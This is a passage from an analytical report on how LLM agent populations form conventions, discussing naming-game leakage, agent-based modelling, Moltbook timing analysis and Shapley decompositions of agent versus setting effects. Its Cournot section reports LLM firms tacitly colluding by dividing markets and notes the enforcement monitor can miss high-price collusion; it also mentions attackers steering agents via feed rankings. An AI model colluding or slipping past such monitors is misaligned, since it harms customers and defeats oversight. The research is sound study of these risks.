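Knowledge of the best move does not as easily explain why the Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q. The experimenters had filled every agent's memory with successful uses of Q, so agents that always repeated a success would have kept using it. The population moved to M instead, so its agents were not just following the strategy that models recommend when asked.

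Flint Ashery and colleagues also say they chose this game with leakage in mind, because its payoffs don't favour any name. They had informally tested the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. In published experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, however, LLMs behaved neither like typical humans nor like players who know the game and cooperate throughout. Recognising a game therefore needn't determine how a model plays it, but evidence from one game is only indirect evidence about another.

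Finally, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their reply that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally, without using anything else it knows about the game. They admit that this would be difficult to test conclusively.

### Why M rather than Q?

Knowing that they are in a coordination game doesn't help agents choose between two equivalent names. If the agents know only to repeat a success and switch after a failure, their strategy treats both names the same, and the program shuffles the order in which it lists the names. Swapping the names in any run that ends on M then gives an equally likely run that ends on Q, so each name should win half the time. The chance that 40 runs would all end on the same name is about 1 in 550 billion.

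The agents must therefore have treated the names differently, as Llama 3.1's responses after two failures confirm. That difference was in the weights, so it came from training somehow. But it probably didn't come from the research that Barrie and Törnberg have in mind, since no theory of coordination predicts that M will beat Q. It more likely came from an accidental difference in how the model learned to handle the two letters.

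The word "leakage" can obscure this difference. Training may have taught the agents to repeat a success, which helps explain why they agree. It may also have made them treat the letters unequally, which helps explain why they agree on M. In both cases, training affected the outcome through the interaction. Flint Ashery and colleagues are right that the bias is hard to reduce to training data alone, but that doesn't mean training data played a small part.

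### Separating training from interaction

The most direct way to show that interaction matters is to change it while keeping the weights fixed. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* did this by changing the number of agents. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The prompt didn't include the population size, so the agents' information about the game can't explain why six agents behaved differently from two. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* applies the same method to networks, varying which agents can interact with each other.

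One can also keep the game the same and change the model. In the group-size study, the four models had nearly identical initial leanings between the words "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Something in the models caused this difference, but the models differ in too many ways for the result to show that it was the training data.

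Barrie and Törnberg suggest that the models may be matching the payoffs to what they know of coordination games. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the payoffs. One agent names an object and another records the name, and neither receives a reward. Populations of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 still moved towards agreement, so this movement does not require a payoff description, although a model might recognise this game too.

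Tanaka explains the agreement by random sampling. An agent that is evenly divided between two names still has to output one of them, and the listener then treats that name as evidence. If agents could send their full probabilities instead, a population that began evenly divided would stay that way. When training gives the agents a slight bias h towards one name, that name wins with a probability of roughly

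1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α)),

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of names in each message, and α is how far one message moves the listener. If m = 1, h = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the favoured name wins about 54% of the time among 8 agents and almost always among 800. Tanaka observed this pattern with the names "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between runs with 8 agents, but with 800 it was consistently "Cat". The same slight bias from training can therefore be nearly irrelevant in a small group and decisive in a large one.

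None of these experiments changes the training data. Barrie and Törnberg think leakage will remain intractable without strict control over that data. Their alternative is to invent a game no model could have seen, since disguising a familiar one with unusual symbols probably wouldn't hide its structure. But then researchers would also need a new theory of human behaviour to compare with the results.

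Experiments on single models show how training data could be controlled. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 and 19 percentage points higher, respectively, than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. After the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, both gaps shrank to about half a point. When they gave this training only to older models, those models scored about 9 and 22 points higher than the same models without it.

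In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers trained models to find security flaws in code and leaked between 20% and 100% of the test material into the training data. Scores rose almost in proportion to the amount leaked, and even 20% raised them by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A similar experiment could settle much of the naming-game dispute. Researchers could train some copies of a model on papers about coordination games and others on the same amount of unrelated text, then have populations of each kind play the same game. If leaked research explains the agreement, the populations trained on the papers should agree sooner or more often. The experiment would work best with a model whose original data contained no such papers, because otherwise all the copies may already have learned the research.

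Researchers can also look for signs of leakage while the agents are playing. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of LLM agents that predict prices in an experimental asset market, searched the agents' stated reasons for words that might reveal knowledge of earlier experiments. OpenAI's o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times across 1,800 explanations, mostly when suggesting how to maximise its earnings. This suggests that o3 recognised it was in an experiment, but not that it was copying known results. The search would miss knowledge that a model used but didn't mention.

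*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LLM agents with the agents usually studied in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which start without prior knowledge and learn by acting and receiving rewards. If such agents form a convention, research leaked into training data can't be the reason. That would show that interaction can be enough to produce a convention, but not that LLM agents reach agreement in the same way.

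### People learn social theory too

Barrie and Törnberg observe that humans have their own form of data leakage. They cite research suggesting that economics students are more likely than other people to play as game theory predicts. The sociologist Anthony Giddens thought this was a basic condition of social science, because its concepts can enter the practices they describe and change them, whereas a theory of gravity doesn't affect how objects fall.

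Where agents learned a strategy is a separate question from whether their interaction produced the agreement. An economics student who learned from a textbook to repeat a successful choice can still be influenced by the other players, and the group can still form a convention. The same is true of LLM agents.

Leakage is more damaging when researchers use LLM populations to test theories about people, because the agents may have learned from the theory being tested. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat LLMs as substitutes for human participants, although they compare their results with human experiments.

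Published studies of LLM populations can also enter the training data of later models. So although the data are only a cause of what the agents do during a single run, over several generations of models they may also be partly an effect of what earlier agents did.

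## How can experiments show that rules and settings shaped an outcome?

The naming game produced a shared name from nothing more than pairs of agents exchanging words. For some social scientists, that is the first thing an explanation of a convention has to achieve. Joshua Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, put the requirement in a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." (This Epstein builds computer models of societies. The philosopher who wrote about ballot cards and bakeries is Brian Epstein.)

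To grow an outcome, a modeller places simulated agents in an environment, gives them simple rules for dealing with their neighbours, and sees whether the outcome appears without a central controller. Such a program is called an agent-based model. The motto applies only to explanations of how a pattern forms. A proof that no seller would gain by changing its price may explain why prices stay where they are without explaining how they got there.

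### What growing a pattern proves

A simulation can be informative even when it fails to reproduce an outcome. Joshua Epstein and colleagues simulated the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in what is now Arizona until they left around 1300. The modellers reconstructed the valley's water, soil and droughts for each year from 800 on and let artificial households decide where to live and plant. The simulated population fell sharply around 1300, as the real one did, but some households always remained. The valley could apparently still have supported people, so the modellers suspect that institutions or culture contributed to the departure.

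A model that reproduces a pattern shows that certain conditions are enough to produce it, but not that those conditions produced it in the real case. Epstein accepts this and calls a successful model only a candidate explanation. He gives the example of a formula that draws a convincing fern, but draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a bit of root, which is not how ferns grow.

The word game has the same problem. Suppose all ten agents end up saying A. An experimenter can produce this result by hiding all the choices and using agents that always say A (T = 1), or by using neutral agents (T = 0.5) and letting everybody see everything. One run isn't enough to distinguish the two setups. Ten runs that all ended on A would be strong evidence against the second, which would produce such a series only once in 1,024 attempts. Hiding the choices is a more direct test, because the agreement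 would disappear if it depended on visibility and remain if it came from training.

Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, separate two parts of a modeller's work. In the generative part, the modeller reproduces the pattern in a simulation to show how it could have come about. In the experimental part, the modeller varies the assumptions one at a time to find out which of them the pattern depends on. They criticise a well-known model of the Marseille fish market for having almost none of the second part. As in the real market, the simulated buyers became loyal to particular sellers and prices stayed unequal. But the modellers varied only how much the buyers differed from one another, so their results don't show which of the other assumptions produced the loyalty.

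Modellers can also vary assumptions known to be false, to check whether the result depends on them. For example, a modeller who has represented a city as a chessboard can rerun the model on a grid whose edges wrap around. If the result stays the same, the shape of the board probably wasn't responsible for it. To explain a real outcome, however, the modeller has to vary something that could realistically have been different, and by a realistic amount.

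### The settings in agent-based models

Many of the assumptions that modellers vary in agent-based models are about the setting, even though these models have a reputation for supporting individualism because they build everything from what agents do. Marchionni and Ylikoski use a model by Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy in which a few true believers support a norm and the large majority privately opposes it. Under pressure from their neighbours, the opponents may comply and even start punishing others to make their own compliance look sincere.

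Whether the norm takes over depends on who can see whom. A small group of believers can start a cascade when agents see only their neighbours, but not when every agent sees all the others. A very small cluster of believers can succeed where a much larger number scattered at random fails. Adding a few random ties between distant agents prevents the cascade, because agents can then judge better how few others really support the norm.

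Marchionni and Ylikoski count all three varied conditions as structural: what agents can observe, how many believers there are and where, and the shape of the network. The shape of the network is clearly structural, but the number of believers is a doubtful case, since one finds it by counting agents with a certain trait. An individualist could reply that people's preferences created the network. They may have, but the network would still explain the cascade, just as a spark explains a fire even if something else explains the spark.

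Many individualists accept institutions in explanations as long as they are only background conditions. Kincaid and Zahle (2022), in *Are ABM explanations in the social sciences inevitably individualist?*, compare this position to treating oxygen as a mere circumstance of a fire and the spark as its active cause. They argue that institutions in agent-based models often play an active part. In one model of a financial economy, a regulator influences the banks, the banks lend according to its rules and the deposits they hold, and households decide how much to save. Some models have no individual people as agents, only firms, banks or political parties.

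An interventionist has less reason to care which causes are active. Removing the oxygen prevents the fire, so oxygen is a difference-maker, and a visibility rule that never changes during a run can be one too. Kincaid and Zahle's example matters for a different reason, which is that an experimenter can't treat the setting as a single variable to switch on or off when institutions respond to one another during the run.

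### Changing one condition at a time

Pierucci and colleagues adapt Joshua Epstein's programme to populations of AI agents. Researchers pick a collective risk, such as collusion, and guess which local conditions would produce it. They then create those conditions to see whether the risk emerges, test ways of preventing it in the same environment, and compare the results with systems in use.

Pierucci and colleagues propose identifying causes through controlled variation. The experimenter keeps the agents' weights and instructions fixed and changes what the agents can see, randomises the order of turns, or shortens the record of past exchanges. If the collective pattern changes, the altered condition probably helped to produce it, and if not, the condition is less likely to be part of the mechanism. They also suggest mixing different models in one population, which changes the agents. They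 introduce rule enforcement when testing remedies. They call their approach a form of methodological individualism, although nearly everything they propose to vary is a feature of the setting.

A factor can affect an outcome without having shaped it. Cutting the server's power would change every pattern, but the power supply is only background, like the copper in Dretske's wire. Experimenters therefore have to compare conditions under which the run still takes place.

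A lack of change is harder to interpret, because a condition may matter only for certain agents. Suppose training has left each of the ten agents in the word game with a 99% chance of saying A. All ten then agree in about 90% of rounds even when they can't see each other's choices, so making the choices visible can raise agreement by only about ten percentage points. An experimenter who hid the choices and checked ten separate runs would have a 37% chance of finding agreement in all ten and concluding that visibility was irrelevant. With agents that have no initial preference, making the choices visible raises agreement from about 0.2% to 100%.

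### Forty-eight news items

Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the method with the experiment on a feed of 48 news items. They wanted to know whether agents endorse an item because others have liked it or because of its position in the list. The agents kept no memory between visits. In one condition they saw no likes, in another they saw the likes that had accumulated from other agents, and in a third they saw like counts that the experimenters had planted. Because the program shuffled the feed, nothing about an item could affect its position, so the shuffling served as an intervention on position.

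The agents preferred the first few slots so strongly that they didn't choose an item far down the list even when it had a great many likes. Some likes raised a top item's chances of being chosen, but additional likes didn't raise them further.

The order of the feed is clearly a constraint that limits the options among which agents select, and it resembles Ross's example of a person choosing between two insurance plans. The order narrows 48 items to a handful, and each agent then picks from the handful, partly by looking at the likes. It does not trigger the choice or favour any particular item within the handful. In Ross's terms it is a strong constraint rather than an extreme one, because all 48 items were in the feed and no rule stopped an agent from picking the last.

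This also means the order can't limit the choice by itself. It narrows the choice only for an agent that rarely gets past the top of the list, a habit that presumably comes from the model's training. The same feed's order would not constrain a model that weighed all 48 items equally.

It is less clear that the experiment found herding, which Pierucci and colleagues define as agents converging on the same items or choices in response to what other agents do. Suppose each agent endorses one of the top four items, and there are 480 visits. If the program shuffles the feed every time, each of the 48 items would get ten endorsements on average. If every agent sees the same fixed order, four items share all 480. So a preference for the top of the list leads to agreement about items only when the agents see similar lists. If only an item's first like affects the agents' choices, likes wouldn't change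 this for long, because the advantage disappears once every item has a like.

A single agent tested alone would probably also prefer the top items, which makes that preference a case of accumulation rather than emergence. It could become a collective effect on a platform that ranks items by likes. An item that got a few early likes would move up, and agents would then choose it because it was near the top. Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled the ranking could steer a whole population without persuasive content or large numbers of likes.

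The evidence is still thin. When Pierucci and colleagues described the experiment, the manuscript reporting it was unpublished, and their summary doesn't include the names of the models, the number of agents or any statistical tests.

### A ban in the prompt and a fine in the market

Payoffs are another part of the setting that an experimenter can change. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, did this with pairs of LLM agents that ran competing firms. In each round, both firms decided how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as the firms' total output of it rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, LLM firms in such a market had each taken over one of the goods without exchanging messages or being told to collude.

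In that earlier study, the firms had an incentive to divide the market. The price of a good was 100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper good was different for each firm. The first two columns of the table compare ordinary competition, in which neither firm gains by changing its own quantities, with a complete division of the market.

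| | Competition | Divided market | Shared market, high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of the good it makes cheaply | 46.7 | 60 | 40 |
| Each firm's output of the other good | 26.7 | 0 | 20 |
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| Collusion tier | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The tiers run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues assign them by measuring how far each firm specialises in one good and how far a single firm dominates the market for each good. Like the collusion index, both measures use the competitive outcome as their baseline.

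The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agents simply tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a fixed text that forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a program outside the agents monitored the public record of quantities, prices and market shares. When it found signs of collusion, it moved a firm from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Firms could also regain good standing. The program never altered the quantities the agents chose.

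Each condition had 90 runs across three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), playing against copies of themselves and against each other. Without any rule, the average tier was 3.1 and half the runs were severe. With outside enforcement, the average fell to 1.8 and the number of severe runs fell from 45 to five (5.6%). The ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. But enforcement didn't restore full competition, since an average of 1.8 is close to the tier labelled "moderate".

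Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect by deterrence. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a penalty, S is what the penalty costs, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the table, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 per round. If a firm that colludes has a 50% chance of a penalty each round, the penalty must cost at least 711. The agents don't have to accept the rule or even approve of it. The setting changes what each choice earns, and the agents choose accordingly.

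This is good evidence that the enforcement package as a whole made a difference, but the package included more than fines. In every round, the program also sent each firm a notice with its current status, a reminder of the penalties and advice on how to recover. The agents in the second condition got only a fixed text. So the third condition changed both what the agents read and what they earned, and either change could have reduced collusion. A factorial design would help separate the two effects by adding a condition with notices but no fines, and another with fines that the agents discover only through their profits, to the original conditions.

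The outcome measure can also miss a different kind of collusion, because the tiers measure only market division, which is what the enforcement program is designed to detect. In the last column of the table, both firms produce some of each good but keep total output low. Customers pay the same price as under complete division and each firm earns more than it would by competing, yet the tier is only 1. Prices can therefore be high even when the tier drops, so one has to check prices and profits separately.

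### When agents learn in different settings

The agents in the Cournot study had fixed weights. If agents are still learning, a change of setting can also change the agents. In *Environmental effects on emergent strategy in micro-scale multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Tovey, Lohrmann and colleagues (2023) simulated ten microscopic swimmers that learned by trial and error. They trained separate groups at five temperatures from 0 to 350 kelvin and repeated the training ten times at each. Molecules in a liquid randomly jostle particles this small, and jostle them more as the temperature rises.

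In the first task, the program rewarded the swimmers for approaching the source of a chemical. At 0 kelvin they spiralled in slowly, which let them collect reward for longer. At 350 kelvin, where the jostling would have knocked them out of that spiral, they headed roughly straight for the source. In the second task, the swimmers had to turn a rod. They gathered at its two ends, where a push has the most effect, and did so most at 150 kelvin. At somewhat higher temperatures they moved inward, perhaps to avoid slipping off.

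The rewards were the same throughout, so they can't explain why the groups adopted different strategies. But the temperature could have affected the result in two ways, by shaping what the swimmers learned and by jostling them while they performed. To separate these effects, one could train a group at 0 kelvin and test it at 350. In the paper's equations, the repulsion between particles is also proportional to temperature. If the simulation followed them exactly, changing the temperature changed the repulsion as well as the jostling.

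A setting can have a lasting effect on a learning agent's weights. If the swimmers trained at 0 kelvin still tended to circle after being moved to a warmer liquid, that tendency would be an agent-level feature, even though a setting had produced it.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum reserved for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 without experimental controls. Agents soon posted about their own consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Many observers took these posts as a sign of what agents do when left to themselves. Security researchers then found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, and journalists found that people could post directly under any agent's name.

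Even where an agent wrote its own posts, its owner had usually written a file describing its personality. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that these files specify what an agent believes, how it communicates and which subjects it takes up, though some leave it more latitude than others. Owners interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) described their influence mostly as supplying material, direction and limits rather than controlling individual posts. One owner's agent said, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." This is weak evidence, because an owner can configure an agent to describe itself that way, but the distinction between strategy and execution is close to the one between constraining and realising variables.

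Owners could also prompt an agent to post right away. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tries to detect this from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more. An owner who steps in makes the gaps between posts less regular. Li measures this by dividing the standard deviation of an agent's gaps by their average length, and treats a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the first group, 54.8% into the second and the rest in between. The remaining 82% of all agents had too few posts to classify.

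The measure is cruder than these percentages suggest. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts at random on half of those occasions, with no human involvement. Its score is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, which puts it in the doubtful middle group. A long interruption can raise the score even more. If an agent posts every four hours for 20 gaps and then loses 68 hours because the site is down, its score is about 1.9, so a perfectly regular agent looks human unless the calculation leaves out the interruption. A person can also look autonomous by writing a script that posts on a timer. Li's autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day.

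Li relies mainly on an actual shutdown to validate the method. After the security breach, the site went offline and reset every agent's access, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that agents under human influence returned first. But Li also attributes a high share of regular agents in the days after the restart to their resuming before human operators did, which contradicts that conclusion. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, since Li gives it as 44 hours but the stated times are about 68 hours apart. There is no record of which posts people had prompted, so the shutdown can't establish how accurate the classification is.

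Li then looked for the first post on each of six subjects that had attracted attention. Irregular agents had started the talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrency. An agent in the middle group had posted the first manifesto against humanity, and Li could not classify the first posters on the other two subjects. None of the first posters was clearly regular, but four classifiable agents picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time.

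The manifestos also fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. Li attributes this to their dependence on human effort, but interest in them may have faded anyway. Without a copy of Moltbook that stayed open for comparison, we can't tell which explanation is right.

Agents often wrote about "my human", and Moltbook's instruction file suggested sharing something they had helped their human with that day. A shared file can make thousands of agents use the same phrase without copying one another, just as shared training can. The phrase became much rarer after the restart, and Li suggests that the shutdown had disrupted these prompts. Moltbook could have tested whether the file's suggestion led agents to use the phrase by leaving it out for a random half of them.

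Design probably also affected which agents interacted. In 85.9% of cases, an agent's first contact with another was a comment on a new post with few votes, and agents seldom commented on each other's posts in return. This fits with agents responding to whatever appears in their feed. But new posts may have made up most of the feed, in which case agents with no preference among posts would have produced a similar figure.

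Finally, Li asks how long human influence lasts once other agents start replying. In threads begun by irregular agents, the average length of a contribution fell from 119 words in the opening post to 16 in replies to replies. In threads begun by regular agents, it fell only from 67 to 38. Li concludes that conversation among agents quickly erases human influence. But length is a poor measure of influence, because even a one-word reply can be shaped by the opening post.

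The feed in the herding experiment was modelled on Moltbook, and a larger copy could test some of these claims directly. Researchers could run agents with the same personality files, block all live prompting, and include the platform's suggestions in only some runs. If the agents still founded religions, live prompting would not be necessary for that outcome. The owners would still influence the agents through their personality files, so the researchers would have to vary those too.

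## Can an outcome be divided into an agents' share and a setting's share?

When an experiment shows that both the agents and the setting affected an outcome, their shares are straightforward to work out if the two causes work separately. But if they interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of the other, part of the effect belongs to both, and any division of that part rests on a convention.

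### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, explains the difficulty using the example of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be a senseless way to decide who did more. Lewontin thinks it makes no more sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

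Dividing an outcome into shares is different from choosing between alternative causes. A geneticist can ask whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare harmful gene or from many ordinary genes acting together with the environment, and the evidence may favour one answer. Similarly, one can ask whether a person or an agent wrote a post on Moltbook. But if an agent wrote it, asking how much of the post came from the agent's weights and how much from its feed is like asking how much of a wall comes from the bricks and how much from the mortar.

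The effect of causes that act together can sometimes be divided between them. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle that accelerates because of both gravity and electricity. Classical physics has one law for the gravitational force and another for the electrical force, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more. If gravity pulls with a force of 3 newtons and electricity pulls the same way with 1, removing gravity takes away 3 newtons whether or not the electrical force is present. One can work this out without comparing the particle to others. No such law gives the amount of cooperation a model produces by itself, because a model does nothing outside a setting.

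### Four cooperation rates

Suppose copies of a model play a repeated game in which each move is either cooperative or selfish. A developer can choose between models a and b, and between protocols 1 and 2. The protocols differ in what the agents see of one another's moves. The table gives the share of moves that are cooperative.

| | Model a | Model b |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Protocol 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

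The rate rises by 0.8 when the developer moves from model a under protocol 1 to model b under protocol 2. Replacing the agents first adds 0.1, and changing the protocol then adds 0.7. Changing the protocol first adds 0.3, and replacing the agents then adds 0.5. The agents' share is therefore 0.1 or 0.5, depending only on which change comes first.

The difference between these figures is the interaction term:

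0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4

The total of 0.8 consists of 0.1 from changing only the agents, 0.3 from changing only the protocol, and another 0.4 that appears only when both change. If the two are changed one after the other, the whole 0.4 is counted towards whichever changes last.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. If N is the set of n factors and v(C) is the change in the outcome when only the factors in C have changed, factor j receives

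φⱼ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C with j) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every group C that leaves out j. With two factors, each order has a weight of one half. The agents receive (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 and the setting receives (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5. Each gets the effect it has alone plus half of the interaction.

The four rates give no reason to split the interaction equally between the agents and the setting. One could also divide it in proportion to their separate effects, 0.1 and 0.3. The agents' share would then be 0.2 and the setting's 0.6, which also add up to 0.8.

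There is a mathematical argument for preferring Shapley's rule. As Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, H. P. Young proved in 1985 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. The shares add up to the total.
2. A factor that never adds anything receives nothing.
3. Two factors that always add the same amount receive the same share.
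4. A factor's share depends only on what that factor adds in each possible case, and doesn't fall when those additions grow.

The proportional rule breaks the fourth condition. Suppose the rates under protocol 2 had been 0.2 for model a and 0.7 for model b. The proportional rule would raise the agents' share from 0.2 to 0.3, even though replacing the agents would still add 0.1 if done first and 0.5 if done last. Anyone who accepts the four conditions has a good reason to use the Shapley value. But these are conditions for a fair or orderly division, and an experimenter could reject one of them without being mistaken about what any model did under any protocol.

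Even with the Shapley value, the shares depend on how one lists the factors. Protocol 2 might consist of two changes, a longer memory and visible past moves, neither of which has any effect without the other. If we count these changes as two factors, the agents come last in only a third of the possible orders. They add 0.5 in those orders and 0.1 in the rest, so their share falls from 0.3 to about 0.23, even though the experiment is the same.

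The shares also depend on the scale on which we measure effects. Model b cooperates twice as often as model a under protocol 1 and 2.25 times as often under protocol 2, so there is hardly any interaction on a multiplicative scale. Averaging the logarithms of these multiples over the two orders gives the agents 34% of the change, compared with 37.5% on the original scale. The same calculation for the rate of selfish moves, which falls from 0.9 to 0.1, gives the agents 43%.

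In the word game, a factor that has no effect alone can still receive a large share of the credit. Raising T from 0.5 to 0.6 and making every choice visible raises the average final share of A from 0.50 to 0.79. Visibility alone leaves the average at 0.50, yet its Shapley value is about a third of the increase, because visibility amplifies the new leaning once T is raised.

### The mix of models and protocols

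Scientists often divide up the variation across many outcomes rather than dividing a single outcome. The usual method, analysis of variance, compares each case with the average, then works out how much of the variation is associated with each of two factors and how much with their interaction. For human traits, the share associated with genetic differences is called heritability.

Lewontin objects that the answer describes a particular population and may not hold elsewhere. The next table applies the method to the four cooperation rates, assuming the two models are equally likely to have either protocol and ignoring random differences between runs. The percentages are rounded.

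| Runs in the study | Agents | Setting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with each model, half under each protocol | 24% | 66% | 11% |
| Half with each model, 90% under protocol 2 | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| All with model b, half under each protocol | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Half with each model, all under protocol 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A given model under a given protocol behaves the same way in every row. If every agent is a copy of model b, differences between agents explain none of the variation. But the model still matters a great deal, because replacing it with model a under protocol 2 would lower cooperation from 0.9 to 0.4. Many of the populations in this report consist of copies of one model, so a study of one such population can't find variation due to the agents' weights, even if those weights strongly affect the result.

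The last row could lead to the opposite mistake, because all the variation comes from the agents, yet the developer could reduce model b's rate from 0.9 to 0.2 by changing the protocol. Lewontin similarly points out that a trait can have a heritability of 1 and still respond to a simple change in the environment, which is why some inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated.

Removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, so a factor's percentage does not tell us how much variation would disappear if the factor stopped varying. In the first row, the variance is 0.095. If the developer makes every agent a copy of model b, the variance rises to 0.1225, because model b is more sensitive to the protocol than model a. If every agent is a copy of model a, it falls to 0.0225.

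Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects are additive. If model b's rate under protocol 2 were 0.5 instead of 0.9, changing the model would always add 0.1 and changing the protocol would always add 0.3. Lewontin says the mix of runs is then irrelevant, which is true of the size of the two effects but not of their shares of the variation. The protocol would account for 90% of the variation if half the runs used each protocol, but only 26% if 99% of them used protocol 2.

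*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) takes the criticism further. It starts from the widely accepted view that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment with a single individual's trait, then argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to comparing them even across a population. By contrast, Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring the distinction between an effect and a measurable factor. The distinction matters for AI agents because finding that 67% of the variation goes with the choice of model doesn't tell us whether the relevant difference is in the models' size, training data or fine-tuning.

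Lewontin would replace the percentages with a "norm of reaction", a record of how each genotype develops in each environment. He redraws fruit fly data showing how many larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. A few kinds did badly at every temperature, but most did better at some than at others, and their ranking often changed. Nobody can make such a record for complex human traits, because one can't raise the same person in several environments. Making one for AI agents is relatively easy, because a developer can copy a model and run it under every protocol. The table of four cooperation rates is a small norm of reaction. A reader can calculate any of the shares above from it, but can't recover the table from any one share.

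### Person and situation

Psychologists have had a similar debate about whether to explain human behaviour mainly by stable traits, such as values and attitudes, or by the situation, though they widely accept that both matter. Ferrarotti and colleagues apply this debate to collectives of LLM agents. They treat what a model learned in training as the "person", and the prompt and history of interaction as the "situation".

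Ferrarotti and colleagues divide agents from setting slightly differently from this report. They count a record of past exchanges in an agent's memory as part of the situation, while this report counts it as a feature of the agent. Erasing every agent's memory would therefore change the situation under their division and the agents under this report's, so the two divisions could give different shares for the same experiment.

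Ferrarotti and colleagues propose an interactionist paradigm with four parts. The first is a theory that explains collective behaviour by how the models' prior knowledge combines with the social context. The second is causal inference, which researchers would use to find out how behaviour spreads and to test rules before adopting them. The third is information theory, which they would use to measure shared knowledge and influence. The fourth is a "sociology of machines", which would study the roles, incentives and norms of AI agents without assuming that theories about people apply to them.

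The causal part deals with what statisticians call interference, where treating one individual also affects others. A standard drug trial can compare treated patients with untreated ones because one patient's pill doesn't cure another. If an experimenter changes the instructions of half the agents in a population, the other half will read what those agents write and may change their behaviour too. Comparing the halves could then make a large effect look small. Ferrarotti and colleagues note that researchers can at least replay an interaction among agents with different prompts, which they can't do with people.

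Mutual information between the agents' outputs, which measures how much one output reduces uncertainty about another, can't separate what training contributed from what interaction contributed. Ferrarotti and colleagues suggest that it can indicate shared norms. But in the earlier example where a laboratory picks at random between models with T = 0.9 and T = 0.1, two agents that never interact have a mutual information of about 0.32 bits. If both agents always say A, it is zero, because their outputs are never uncertain.

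Ferrarotti and colleagues also want benchmarks that isolate the contributions of person and situation. This calls for care, because in their own theory collective behaviour comes from the interplay of the two. Researchers could run every model in every situation and publish all the results, as Lewontin would recommend. Publishing only a percentage for person and another for situation would hide the interplay.

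Their main example is the naming game, which they take as evidence that interaction can override individual characteristics. "Override" is too strong, since each agent's weights determined how it responded to the histories that interaction produced.

Ferrarotti and colleagues then consider three objections. One comes from La Malfa and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that systems of LLM agents lack native social behaviour, and that developers should train models together and follow the established principles of multi-agent systems instead of creating new frameworks. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that social training is only one way to design agents, and that researchers would still need to study how socially trained agents behave in different contexts. This reply seems right, because such training would add a column to the table of models and protocols but wouldn't make the table unnecessary.

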